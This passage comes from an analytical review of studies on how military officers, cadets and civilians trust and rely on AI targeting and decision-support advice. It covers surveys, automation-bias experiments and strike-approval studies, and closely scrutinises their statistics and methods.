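| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | < 0.05 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
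| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | < 0.10 | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) |

The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference to trust. Trust was also low, at 0.58 (0.54–0.61), when the system saved the fewest soldiers. It was no higher under international rules than under American ones, which averaged 0.66. The results at the bottom of the table are the least certain. Lushenko counts p-values below 0.10 as statistically significant, and with some twenty comparisons, about two would fall below that threshold by chance even if no feature mattered.

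He concludes that officers are sceptical of AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the average rating was around 0.65, on the trusting side of neutral, and even the scenarios with the most civilian deaths were rated only slightly below it. It might be fairer to say that these officers were mildly trusting, under certain conditions.

Officers trusted shared control most, at 0.68, and gave significantly lower ratings to both full autonomy and manually operated systems, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy lowered trust by a further 0.12 when the system was used for strikes.

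Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, which raises doubt about what the scale measured. Lushenko defines trust by whether a technology will perform as expected, but a system could do that and still kill hundreds of civilians. One officer said he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a view about acceptable losses more than reliability. The ratings probably combine confidence that the system works with moral approval of the results.

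### Battlefield systems and strategic decisions

Lushenko's two accounts appear to describe the same survey, since they give the same month, colleges and nine features, and include several identical comments from officers. The Modern War Institute article presents the answers as attitudes to working with machines on the battlefield, but the journal article presents them as attitudes to AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis or end a war.

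The battlefield reading fits the questions better, because the scenario describes equipment that an army uses in combat and never mentions a strategic choice. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over between the tactical and strategic levels because senior officers are responsible for connecting the two. He also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which counts against that argument. He suggests that doubters repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

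Lushenko did vary the level of decision in a separate experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). He ran it at the same colleges in the same month. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, overseen by either people or machines. A fifth group read a version that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight.

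Compared with the fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic decisions under human oversight. Only the larger drop was significant in both analyses he reports. He doesn't say how many officers took part. If the number was similar to that in the conjoint survey, each group had about 20 people, so a few unusual answers could shift an average.

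### Support without trust

Officers in the same experiment were asked separately whether they supported the technology. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5% higher than in the fifth group. It was also significantly higher than trust in the same technology, a gap Lushenko calls a "trust paradox". He calls the use of machine oversight for tactical decisions "minotaur warfare" because the machine directs the people, as the minotaur's bull's head directs its human body.

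The term comes from research on civilians, which can't show what soldiers think. In 2023 the political scientist Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and two other colleagues reported that members of the American public supported uses of AI that they did not trust. A 2026 summary of Lushenko's work, ANU's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, attributes the paradox to the benefits people expect and to their belief that humans will stay in charge. That belief doesn't explain the officers' answers well, because the gap between their trust and their support appeared where the machine was in charge.

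Lushenko suspects that officers feel obliged to back a technology their leaders call decisive. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, he says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". His survey doesn't test this explanation against simpler ones. Officers may support adopting a system because they think it is better than the alternatives, just as a soldier may sensibly want body armour that he doesn't trust to stop every bullet.

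Rivalry could produce the same gap, because a rival's progress can be a reason to buy a system without being evidence that it works. In the 2023 experiment, officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust it more, but this is a correlation between two opinions. When the conjoint survey randomly varied who else had adopted the technology, trust hardly changed. A few officers said they felt less confident if China had it, because China might also have developed countermeasures.

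When a poll finds officers in favour of military AI, their answers could reflect their view of the competition with China. The poll may therefore not show whether they would accept a particular recommendation from decision-support software.

### Cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The article gives no effect sizes for the cadets, so it is unclear how much they differed from the senior officers.

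In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow dispute the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In Lushenko's later summary, the main similarity between cadets and senior officers is that neither group endorsed handing decisions over to machines entirely.

On the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. To test that, someone would have to question cadets before and after such training. More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be, and his colleague Adam Henschke distinguished between trusting a system and whether the system deserves that trust. A cadet who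 accepts more false identifications for the sake of the mission may fully understand the trade-off, but a false identification in a strike can lead to a civilian's death.

### Other forces and people who have handled the systems

Finnish officers offer a useful comparison because researchers surveyed them in both 2023 and 2025. Turunen and Keinonen report in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* that 134 students on Finland's general staff officer course replied, 69% of those invited. Respondents were told to assume that each use of AI was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

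One question put to military personnel was whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many said they could if the system had proved reliable in tests and in practice and if they understood how it worked. Some expected it to make fewer mistakes than a single person. Others said they were not yet ready to rely on it.

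Another question was whether forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Opinion had moved clearly against such a limit by autumn 2025, when most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, often because restraint would give the enemy an advantage. Each year's course has different students, so the change may reflect who attended as well as what they had seen of the technology. The Finnish answers also show how easily support for AI can be confused with trust in it, since fear of Russian AI is a reason to field a system but not evidence that the system is accurate.

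According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the American officers he had studied.

All these people were officers or future officers on courses. A US Army programme studied soldiers more like those who would use AI-enabled weapons in the field. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry. Some took part in table-top or virtual exercises, while others handled armed drones and four-legged robots. At one event, 23 soldiers also assessed AI-enabled mission-planning software, which is closer to decision support.

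The researchers wrote new questions because existing trust questionnaires came mostly from civilians or from young personnel with little experience of operations. Some questions asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire. The paper reports no trust scores. A statistical check suggested that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Real equipment also brought problems that a written scenario leaves out. One live exercise ended after all three drones broke, and a malfunction prevented two of six soldiers from completing a round of practice with the armed robot.

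In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the controllers and observers who help direct air strikes in support of ground troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when those troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The study covered drones, not software that recommends targets.

None of these studies surveyed people who use targeting software, such as the Maven Smart System, about the software they work with. The published surveys therefore don't show whether daily use makes analysts more trusting, more wary or better at knowing when the software fails. Armed forces may have asked those users privately.

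### From an answer to an action

Lushenko acknowledges that his questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also told officers how precise the system is and how many civilians will die, information that no targeting officer has. Their trust rose with precision, which shows that officers value accuracy when someone tells them about it. The survey didn't test whether they could judge accuracy for themselves, as calibrated trust requires.

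The samples also limit the results. Lushenko calls his war-college sample a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. It is also dated, because the officers answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, before language models were widely used in targeting and before the US war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues note that American forces used AI decision support in that war. Defense One (2026) reports that the arrival of language models led West Point to make leadership alongside machines a special academic focus in 2024–25. Today's cadets may know much more about AI than those Lushenko questioned, which could raise or lower their trust in it.

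Even a large, recent survey would not show whether officers act on the trust they report. An officer who distrusts the software may still follow it if he has too little time to check it. Lushenko notes that social pressure can also shape the use of AI in a hierarchy, since subordinates watch what their leaders endorse. Under such pressure, an officer's private opinion would predict even less about what he does in a headquarters.

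Researchers could test whether stated trust predicts reliance by asking people how much they trust a system and then recording how often they follow its correct and its wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues asked West Point cadets general questions about trust in AI in an experiment that also recorded their choices. In Australia, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, compared decisions to shoot or hold fire with and without software that labels people and objects on a screen, but did not measure attitudes. In their 2024 experiments, the labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where participants felt sure of what they saw and had little need for AI, whatever they thought of it. An analyst looking at a blurred figure on a drone feed has much more reason to defer to the label.

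## Experiments on identifying targets with AI advice

Researchers can measure reliance on advice by letting people answer a question alone, giving them advice and recording whether they change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024. In 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

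### The aircraft task

Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two militaries' aircraft differed in wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. Respondents first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds. In the first five test rounds, they had ten seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the last five, they had seven seconds and couldn't see one of the three features at all.

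After giving a first answer, respondents usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. These three differences produced eight conditions. In a ninth, respondents received no advice and their first answer was final.

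In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, a respondent might decide that an aircraft was friendly and then see a well-tested algorithm identify it as an enemy. The respondent could keep the first answer or change it. People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Respondents changed their answers most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for an algorithm than for a person. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained person. Respondents with better practice scores also relied less on AI. Those with no correct practice answers changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

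The practice scores give some reason to doubt the data. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing between the two possible answers would give an average of 2.5. Many may have misunderstood the task or not tried very hard. Also, someone who can't tell which aircraft is which has good reason to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

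### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They combined respondents' familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and their score on two quiz questions into one index of AI background. With other characteristics held constant, people who ranked lowest on this index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people in the middle of the index and fell to 16% for those at the top.

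The paper compares this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In its account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners rely on it too much, and people with a strong background rely on it about as much as they should.

The numbers measure how often respondents changed their answers after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they are not error rates. A switch from a wrong answer to a correct one counts the same as the reverse. It is also odd to read 20% as aversion at one end of the curve and 16% as good calibration at the other. The most knowledgeable group changed their answers least, and the rate alone can't show whether they were discerning or stubborn.

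An appendix to the study has better evidence. Horowitz and Kahn looked at whether respondents who had scored below 60% during practice corrected mistakes or introduced them when they changed their answers. After AI advice, about half of the changes were corrections among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it, at least if they were weak at the task.

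Very few people were near the top of the scale, though. The average on the index was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions. The researchers also didn't assign people to learn about AI, so those who know more about it may differ in other ways, such as being better educated or taking surveys more carefully. The statistical models adjust for education but can't adjust for every such difference.

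Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel who identify aircraft to do the task differently, but their later study with Samotin gives a reason to doubt that.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take a survey in May 2025, and 236 completed it. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

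The cadets were much better at the task from the start. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also changed their answers after advice a little over half as often as the civilians did. This holds for both sets of figures in the paper, which are 6.5% against 11.6% in the text and 14% against 23% in the descriptive tables.

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6% for those still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians' rates hardly varied with either testing or the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and in real life a system that has passed extensive tests probably is more reliable. In the experiment, however, the researchers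 randomised whether the advice was correct, so the claim about testing that the cadets responded to had no connection with the adviser's accuracy.

People's stated trust in AI predicted their behaviour poorly. Cadets had a very slightly more favourable overall opinion of AI than civilians (an average of 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but were less willing to change their answers. The two groups did differ on particular questions, such as whether AI is generally more accurate than humans. Civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. When the researchers modelled who followed wrong advice, a person's overall opinion of AI did not predict it.

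In the larger study, Horowitz and Kahn reported that people with more trust in AI tended to change their answers more. But some of the study's regression models, which hold AI background constant, show a small effect in the opposite direction.

### How often people followed wrong advice

The best-known result of the West Point study is that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians (3.9% compared with 9.0%). Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against what they saw, and counted the times someone changed a right answer to match a wrong AI recommendation. They found 20 such cases among cadets and 143 among civilians, and divided these by 516 and 1,592 respectively. Both rates are low partly because of these denominators.

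Those totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The advice was correct in about half of these, so cadets could not make the mistake in question there.

Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong AI advice. After adjusting for sex, age, practice score, AI background and opinions of AI, it predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Halving the denominators gives almost the same rates, 7.8% for cadets (20 out of 258) and 18.0% for civilians (143 out of 796). These higher rates are better measures of how people respond to a wrong recommendation than the rates calculated with the full denominators.

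Even these include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. For example, a cadet might wrongly call an aircraft friendly and then read that the AI also identified it as friendly. The AI could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the rates among those people would be roughly 10% for cadets and 35% for civilians.

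| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong advice | Civilians who switched to the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice, as the model predicts (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Only those in which the first answer was right, as a rough estimate | about 10% | about 35% |

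The rough estimates could be far off, because practice had no time limit. For example, if civilians' first answers in the test were right 65% of the time, their rate would be about 28%. Cadets did better than civilians whichever denominator is used.

None of these figures measures how often people ended up with a wrong identification. If a cadet's first answer was wrong 23% of the time, as it was during practice, the AI confirmed a mistake in nearly a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably did not count these cases as automation bias, since the cadet had made the mistake unaided. In a headquarters, though, the identification would still be wrong, and the officer and the software would agree on it.

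### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that West Point had apparently not reduced the cadets' reluctance to follow correct advice.

This figure almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI. The researchers defined following the advice as changing an answer to match it, and they coded "rejecting correct advice" as algorithm aversion. Under that definition, a cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, sees that the AI gave the same answer and keeps it has rejected correct advice, because the cadet's answer did not change.

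The counts support this reading. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice. Their first answers were wrong 23% of the time, and at that rate they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 rounds.

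So neither the 45% nor the comparison between the two groups can show distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer, but counting agreement as rejection is a more basic problem.

A better measure would use only the rounds in which correct advice disagreed with the person's first answer. The published totals allow a rough estimate. If cadets failed to switch in 229 of about 258 rounds with correct advice, they switched in about 29. They had about 59 chances to do so, which means they accepted about half of the corrections, compared with a tenth of the wrong recommendations. The exact shares depend on how often their first answers were right, but if that was at least half the time, cadets followed correct advice more readily than wrong advice. That would be good evidence of calibration, and better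 than anything the paper claims for them, though it comes from only 49 changes of mind.

The same calculation doesn't show whether civilians could tell correct advice from wrong advice. They switched to correct advice about 78 times and to wrong advice 143 times, but how to interpret those counts depends on whether their first answers were right more than about 65% of the time.

### Why the study cannot credit training

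Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to their education. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation, but say they cannot prove it and that the cause is outside the scope of their paper.

West Point cadets applied and were selected rather than assigned at random, and applicants may already differ from other young people in diligence or interest in aircraft. Every cadet in the sample attended an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Among the cadets, 72% were men and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The model adjusts for some of these differences, including sex, but not for country.

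The samples were also collected three years apart, civilians in 2022 and cadets in 2025. By 2025, students had got used to ChatGPT and had seen it make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much. The first point is true but irrelevant to how people respond to advice from an AI. The second is harder to accept in the case of university students, who were among the heaviest users of AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cadets' stronger AI background undoubtedly reflects greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

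Differences in attention may also explain part of the gap between civilians and cadets. The civilians' practice score was barely better than guessing, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after every answer. Someone who chose at random both before and after the advice would appear to commit automation bias in 25% of rounds with wrong advice, because they would start right half the time and then change half of those answers. The cadets may have taken more care because their course director had sent them the survey. However, cadets still do better in the model that adjusts for practice scores.

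The same model gives little support to the idea that AI education caused the cadets' advantage. If knowing about AI protected people from bad advice, a stronger AI background should have predicted fewer mistakes, and it did not. This result isn't decisive, because the model tested for a straight-line relationship and Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts a curve. Still, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers accounted for AI background, so something else about West Point or its students was probably involved. It could equally be military training, selection or motivation.

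Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could be effective, and that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To find out whether training is effective, researchers could test cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, alongside students at an ordinary American university. Better still, they could randomly choose which cadets take a course on AI before being tested.

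### Advice on whether to kill

The West Point results look reassuring compared with those in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, ran two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. When a robot disagreed with them, most deferred to it.

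In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, and could then change their answer. Finally, they chose whether to fire, and they were never told if their answers had been right.

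The robot gave random advice, disagreeing with participants half the time whether or not they were correct. It introduced itself by saying that it could process images but could make mistakes, and it stressed that the decision was the participants' to make. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real.

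| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, mainly from a university, in a laboratory | 423, more varied, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

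Accuracy fell only in rounds where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so final accuracy across all rounds of the first experiment was probably about 63%. UC Merced reports that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%, without mentioning that this figure covers only the rounds with disagreement.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. In the second, when participants disagreed with the robot, they deferred to an expressive humanoid 67.9% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box 65.1% of the time. Of these designs, the text box is by far the closest to real targeting software.

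Participants who felt unsure were the most likely to defer to the robot. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent were also more likely to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues take this to suggest that participants believed the robot was competent and were not merely being polite.

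Participants resisted the robot's advice somewhat more when it favoured killing. They were less likely to change their mind if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies.

The first experiment also showed some signs that people could tell good advice from bad. The averages suggest that when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer about 72% of the time if it was wrong and about 53% of the time if it was right. In the second experiment, the averages suggest the reverse, with about 62% changing when wrong and 70% when right. Yet using a statistical model, the researchers again found that people who had been right were less likely to change. It isn't clear how to reconcile the averages with the model.

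Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, although the robot's opinion was random and gave them no reason to be. The West Point figures don't cover this case, in which the AI confirms what a person already thinks. An officer who has misidentified a building may become more confident in the mistake if the software agrees.

### Why the two sets of results differ

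Differences between soldiers and civilians can't easily explain how far apart the experiments' results are. By the rough estimate above, even the civilians in the West Point study changed their answer to follow wrong advice in only about a third of the cases where their first answer had been right. Holbrook's participants changed theirs in well over half of all disagreements with the advice.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether people could check their answer against the image. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could look again at the wings and the tail. In Holbrook's task, nothing in the image showed whether it had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol, so participants had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted a situation with high stakes and missing information, and did not try to reproduce military procedures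 for identifying targets.

"Overtrust" is a debatable name for this result, because participants had no way to discover that the advice deserved no trust. Someone who is about half sure of an answer is not foolish to change it when a partner that can supposedly process images disagrees. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than they would to a colleague who sounded equally competent. The West Point study did include a human adviser, and the difference between AI and human advice was small.

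People may be more wary of a machine's moral advice than of the information it provides. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical dilemmas, found that participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Identifying a target counts as intel in this sense, so distrust of a robot's moral advice would offer little protection against a wrong identification.

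One reason the rates from both tasks are hard to apply to military targeting is that participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Analysts who use targeting software often see a building only after the software has flagged it. An analyst who has not yet formed a view may find it easier to accept the software's advice, because they have no earlier answer to defend.

The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than any force would knowingly tolerate. Attentive participants in the aircraft task could have noticed this in the easier rounds and become warier. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A system that is right 98 times in 100 may produce fewer mistakes, but its users could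 be worse at catching the two it gets wrong. Both features suggest that cadets using real software might catch a smaller share of its errors than they did in the survey, though neither experiment tested this.

### Missing what the software did not flag

All the errors described so far are commission errors. The West Point survey could not measure omission errors, because respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice.

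The classic military experiments on omission long predate today's AI. In the late 1990s Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois, studied people searching simulated terrain for hidden military targets through a helmet-mounted display, which gave cues pointing to some of the targets. In a 1999 paper with a colleague, they reported that the cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected, unmarked targets, including some that were more important.

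Even a cue that pointed accurately at a tank could lead the searcher to overlook something more dangerous nearby. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. A person who checked every cue perfectly would avoid commission errors but could still make this mistake.

Software that draws boxes around vehicles and people in a video feed works in much the same way as those cues. Suppose it marks a truck with a rocket launcher but doesn't mark a child beside a wall. An analyst who concentrates on the truck may confirm it correctly, and the force may then attack a lawful target without anyone noticing the child. An omission in targeting can mean a missed enemy, but it can also mean that a commander weighs the expected civilian harm without counting a civilian who is there.

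The old results can't provide a rate of omission errors for modern systems, which mark far more objects and use different displays. Kahn and colleagues list these errors as a subject for future research. Researchers could measure them by showing two groups of analysts the same footage, one with the software's boxes and one without, and counting how often each group misses a person the software failed to mark. They would also need to vary how often the software fails, because analysts who rarely see it miss anything may stop searching the rest of the picture. Yeh and Wickens similarly varied the reliability of their cues in a follow-up study in 2001.

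## Experiments on approving strikes and opening fire

Identifying a target and deciding to attack it are different judgements. An officer can accept that a building is a rocket store and still refuse to bomb it because of the families next door. The aircraft task tested only identification, but researchers in Israel and Australia have asked military personnel to decide whether to approve strikes or open fire, and varied the help they got from software.

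### Strikes proposed by people and by software

Shereshevsky ran the Israeli study with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Shereshevsky complains that lawyers assume rubber-stamping without testing for it.

Researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total, according to their paper's abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants judged simulated strikes, some using intelligence from human officers and others using intelligence from the software.

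Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias. He warns that this is a single study "with clear limitations".

The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give the direction of these results but not their size, so approval for a strike proposed by software might have been two percentage points lower or twenty. They also don't report how many participants had ever approved a real strike, and "military personnel" could mean anyone from a targeting officer to a truck driver.

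In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) made no prediction about whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

This result counts against Dorsey and Moffett's claim that an algorithm's label carries more authority than an analyst's hunch, since participants gave less weight to the algorithm than to the officers. It also fits poorly with the idea of a moral buffer. If people could shift blame onto software, they should find its strikes easier to approve, especially those likely to kill civilians.

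It is not a direct test of the moral buffer, though, because neither the abstract nor the essay mentions asking participants about responsibility. Participants may have felt that a fellow officer would share the blame for a bad strike and that a computer could not. In that case, they would have refused strikes recommended by the software partly to protect themselves.

### What a lower approval rate means

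The experiments show only that people preferred one source to another, although the abstract calls this algorithmic aversion. Whether the preference was a mistake depends on how accurate each source is, which can't be checked because the building was simulated and had no real occupants.

Approval rates alone can't show whether reviewers' distrust of software is harmful. In an invented example, 80 of 100 proposed strikes are sound and 20 are not. When the proposals come from human officers, reviewers approve 92 of them, 76 sound and 16 unsound. When the same proposals come from software, they approve 82. If those are 76 sound strikes and 6 unsound ones, distrust of the software has stopped ten unsound strikes without stopping any sound ones. If they are 66 sound and 16 unsound, it has stopped ten sound strikes and no unsound ones. The approval rate is ten points lower in both cases, but only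 the second is algorithm aversion in the harmful sense.

A commander could also have good reasons to prefer the human source. An analyst can answer questions about a report, may know things that are not in the file and has a reputation to lose. A commander who does not know the software's error rate can also reasonably take that uncertainty into account. These reasons would be much weaker if the commander knew the software was more accurate.

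The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise simply because officers require more certainty before approving such strikes. It need not reflect a special dislike of machines in moral matters. Suppose an officer must be 70% sure of a target to approve a strike in an empty field and 88% sure to approve one that will probably kill bystanders. She is 90% sure when a colleague identifies the target and 85% sure when the software does. She would approve both strikes in the empty field, but near bystanders she would approve only the one based on her colleague's identification, even though her confidence in the two sources differs by the same five points in both places.

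The finding of "no automation bias" is also limited to Shereshevsky's comparison, which tests whether people deferred to software more than to human officers. It does not show how often people approve wrong recommendations regardless of source, which is the worry about approval as a formality. If participants had approved 95% of the software's strikes and 98% of the officers' strikes, the result would count as a preference for people, but both kinds of approval could still be close to automatic.

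This may be why the study's findings and the accounts from Gaza can both be accurate. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told reporters he spent about 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system. The military replies that Lavender is a database and that a listing alone did not make anyone a lawful target. Study participants have no queue of targets waiting, and they know that someone is studying their answers. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether that scrutiny had changed how participants behaved.

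### When participants could see more of the reasoning

The second experiment added "explainable AI" features, information that helps a user see why the system recommends a target. According to the abstract, these features reduced algorithmic aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but Shereshevsky writes in the essay that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

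"Eliminated" probably means that the researchers could no longer detect a difference. If about 1,000 people took part in the second experiment, with half seeing each source and each person judging one strike, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly six percentage points. A real difference of three or four points could therefore go undetected. The margin would be smaller if each person judged several strikes.

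It is also unclear how the gap closed. Participants may have become more willing to approve the software's strikes, less willing to approve the officers' strikes, or both. The difference would matter in a war because, if explanations mainly raise approval of the software's recommendations, a force that adds explanations to its system will carry out more strikes. That increase will please people who think officers reject too many good recommendations and worry people who fear mass approval.

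The result fits the idea that people were reacting more to missing information than to machines themselves. When reviewers have little detail, the source is one of the few clues to whether the intelligence is good, so it should matter less once they can see what the recommendation is based on. Giving the source less weight would then be sensible, but it doesn't show that reviewers became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, because an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

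### The Australian gunners

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues begin by observing that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to the software. The Australian researchers gave participants a weapon to fire and something to look at.

The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, from the army, navy and air force. Four of them had combat experience and ten had operated a remote weapon, in training or on a mission. Each played a gunner in a protected shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, watching through a camera and covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The briefing described a hostile area where civilians also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. Participants could open fire only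 after positively identifying hostile intent.

Participants watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, and used a mouse to aim and shoot. In one series, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Role players acted out the scenes, and the person produced the object at the end of each clip. The correct decision was to shoot anyone with a rifle or gun and to hold fire otherwise.

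The researchers added text labels to some clips, imitating software that draws boxes around people and objects and labels them. A third of the scenarios had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. The labels were on screen while participants were still deciding, unlike the advice in the aircraft task.

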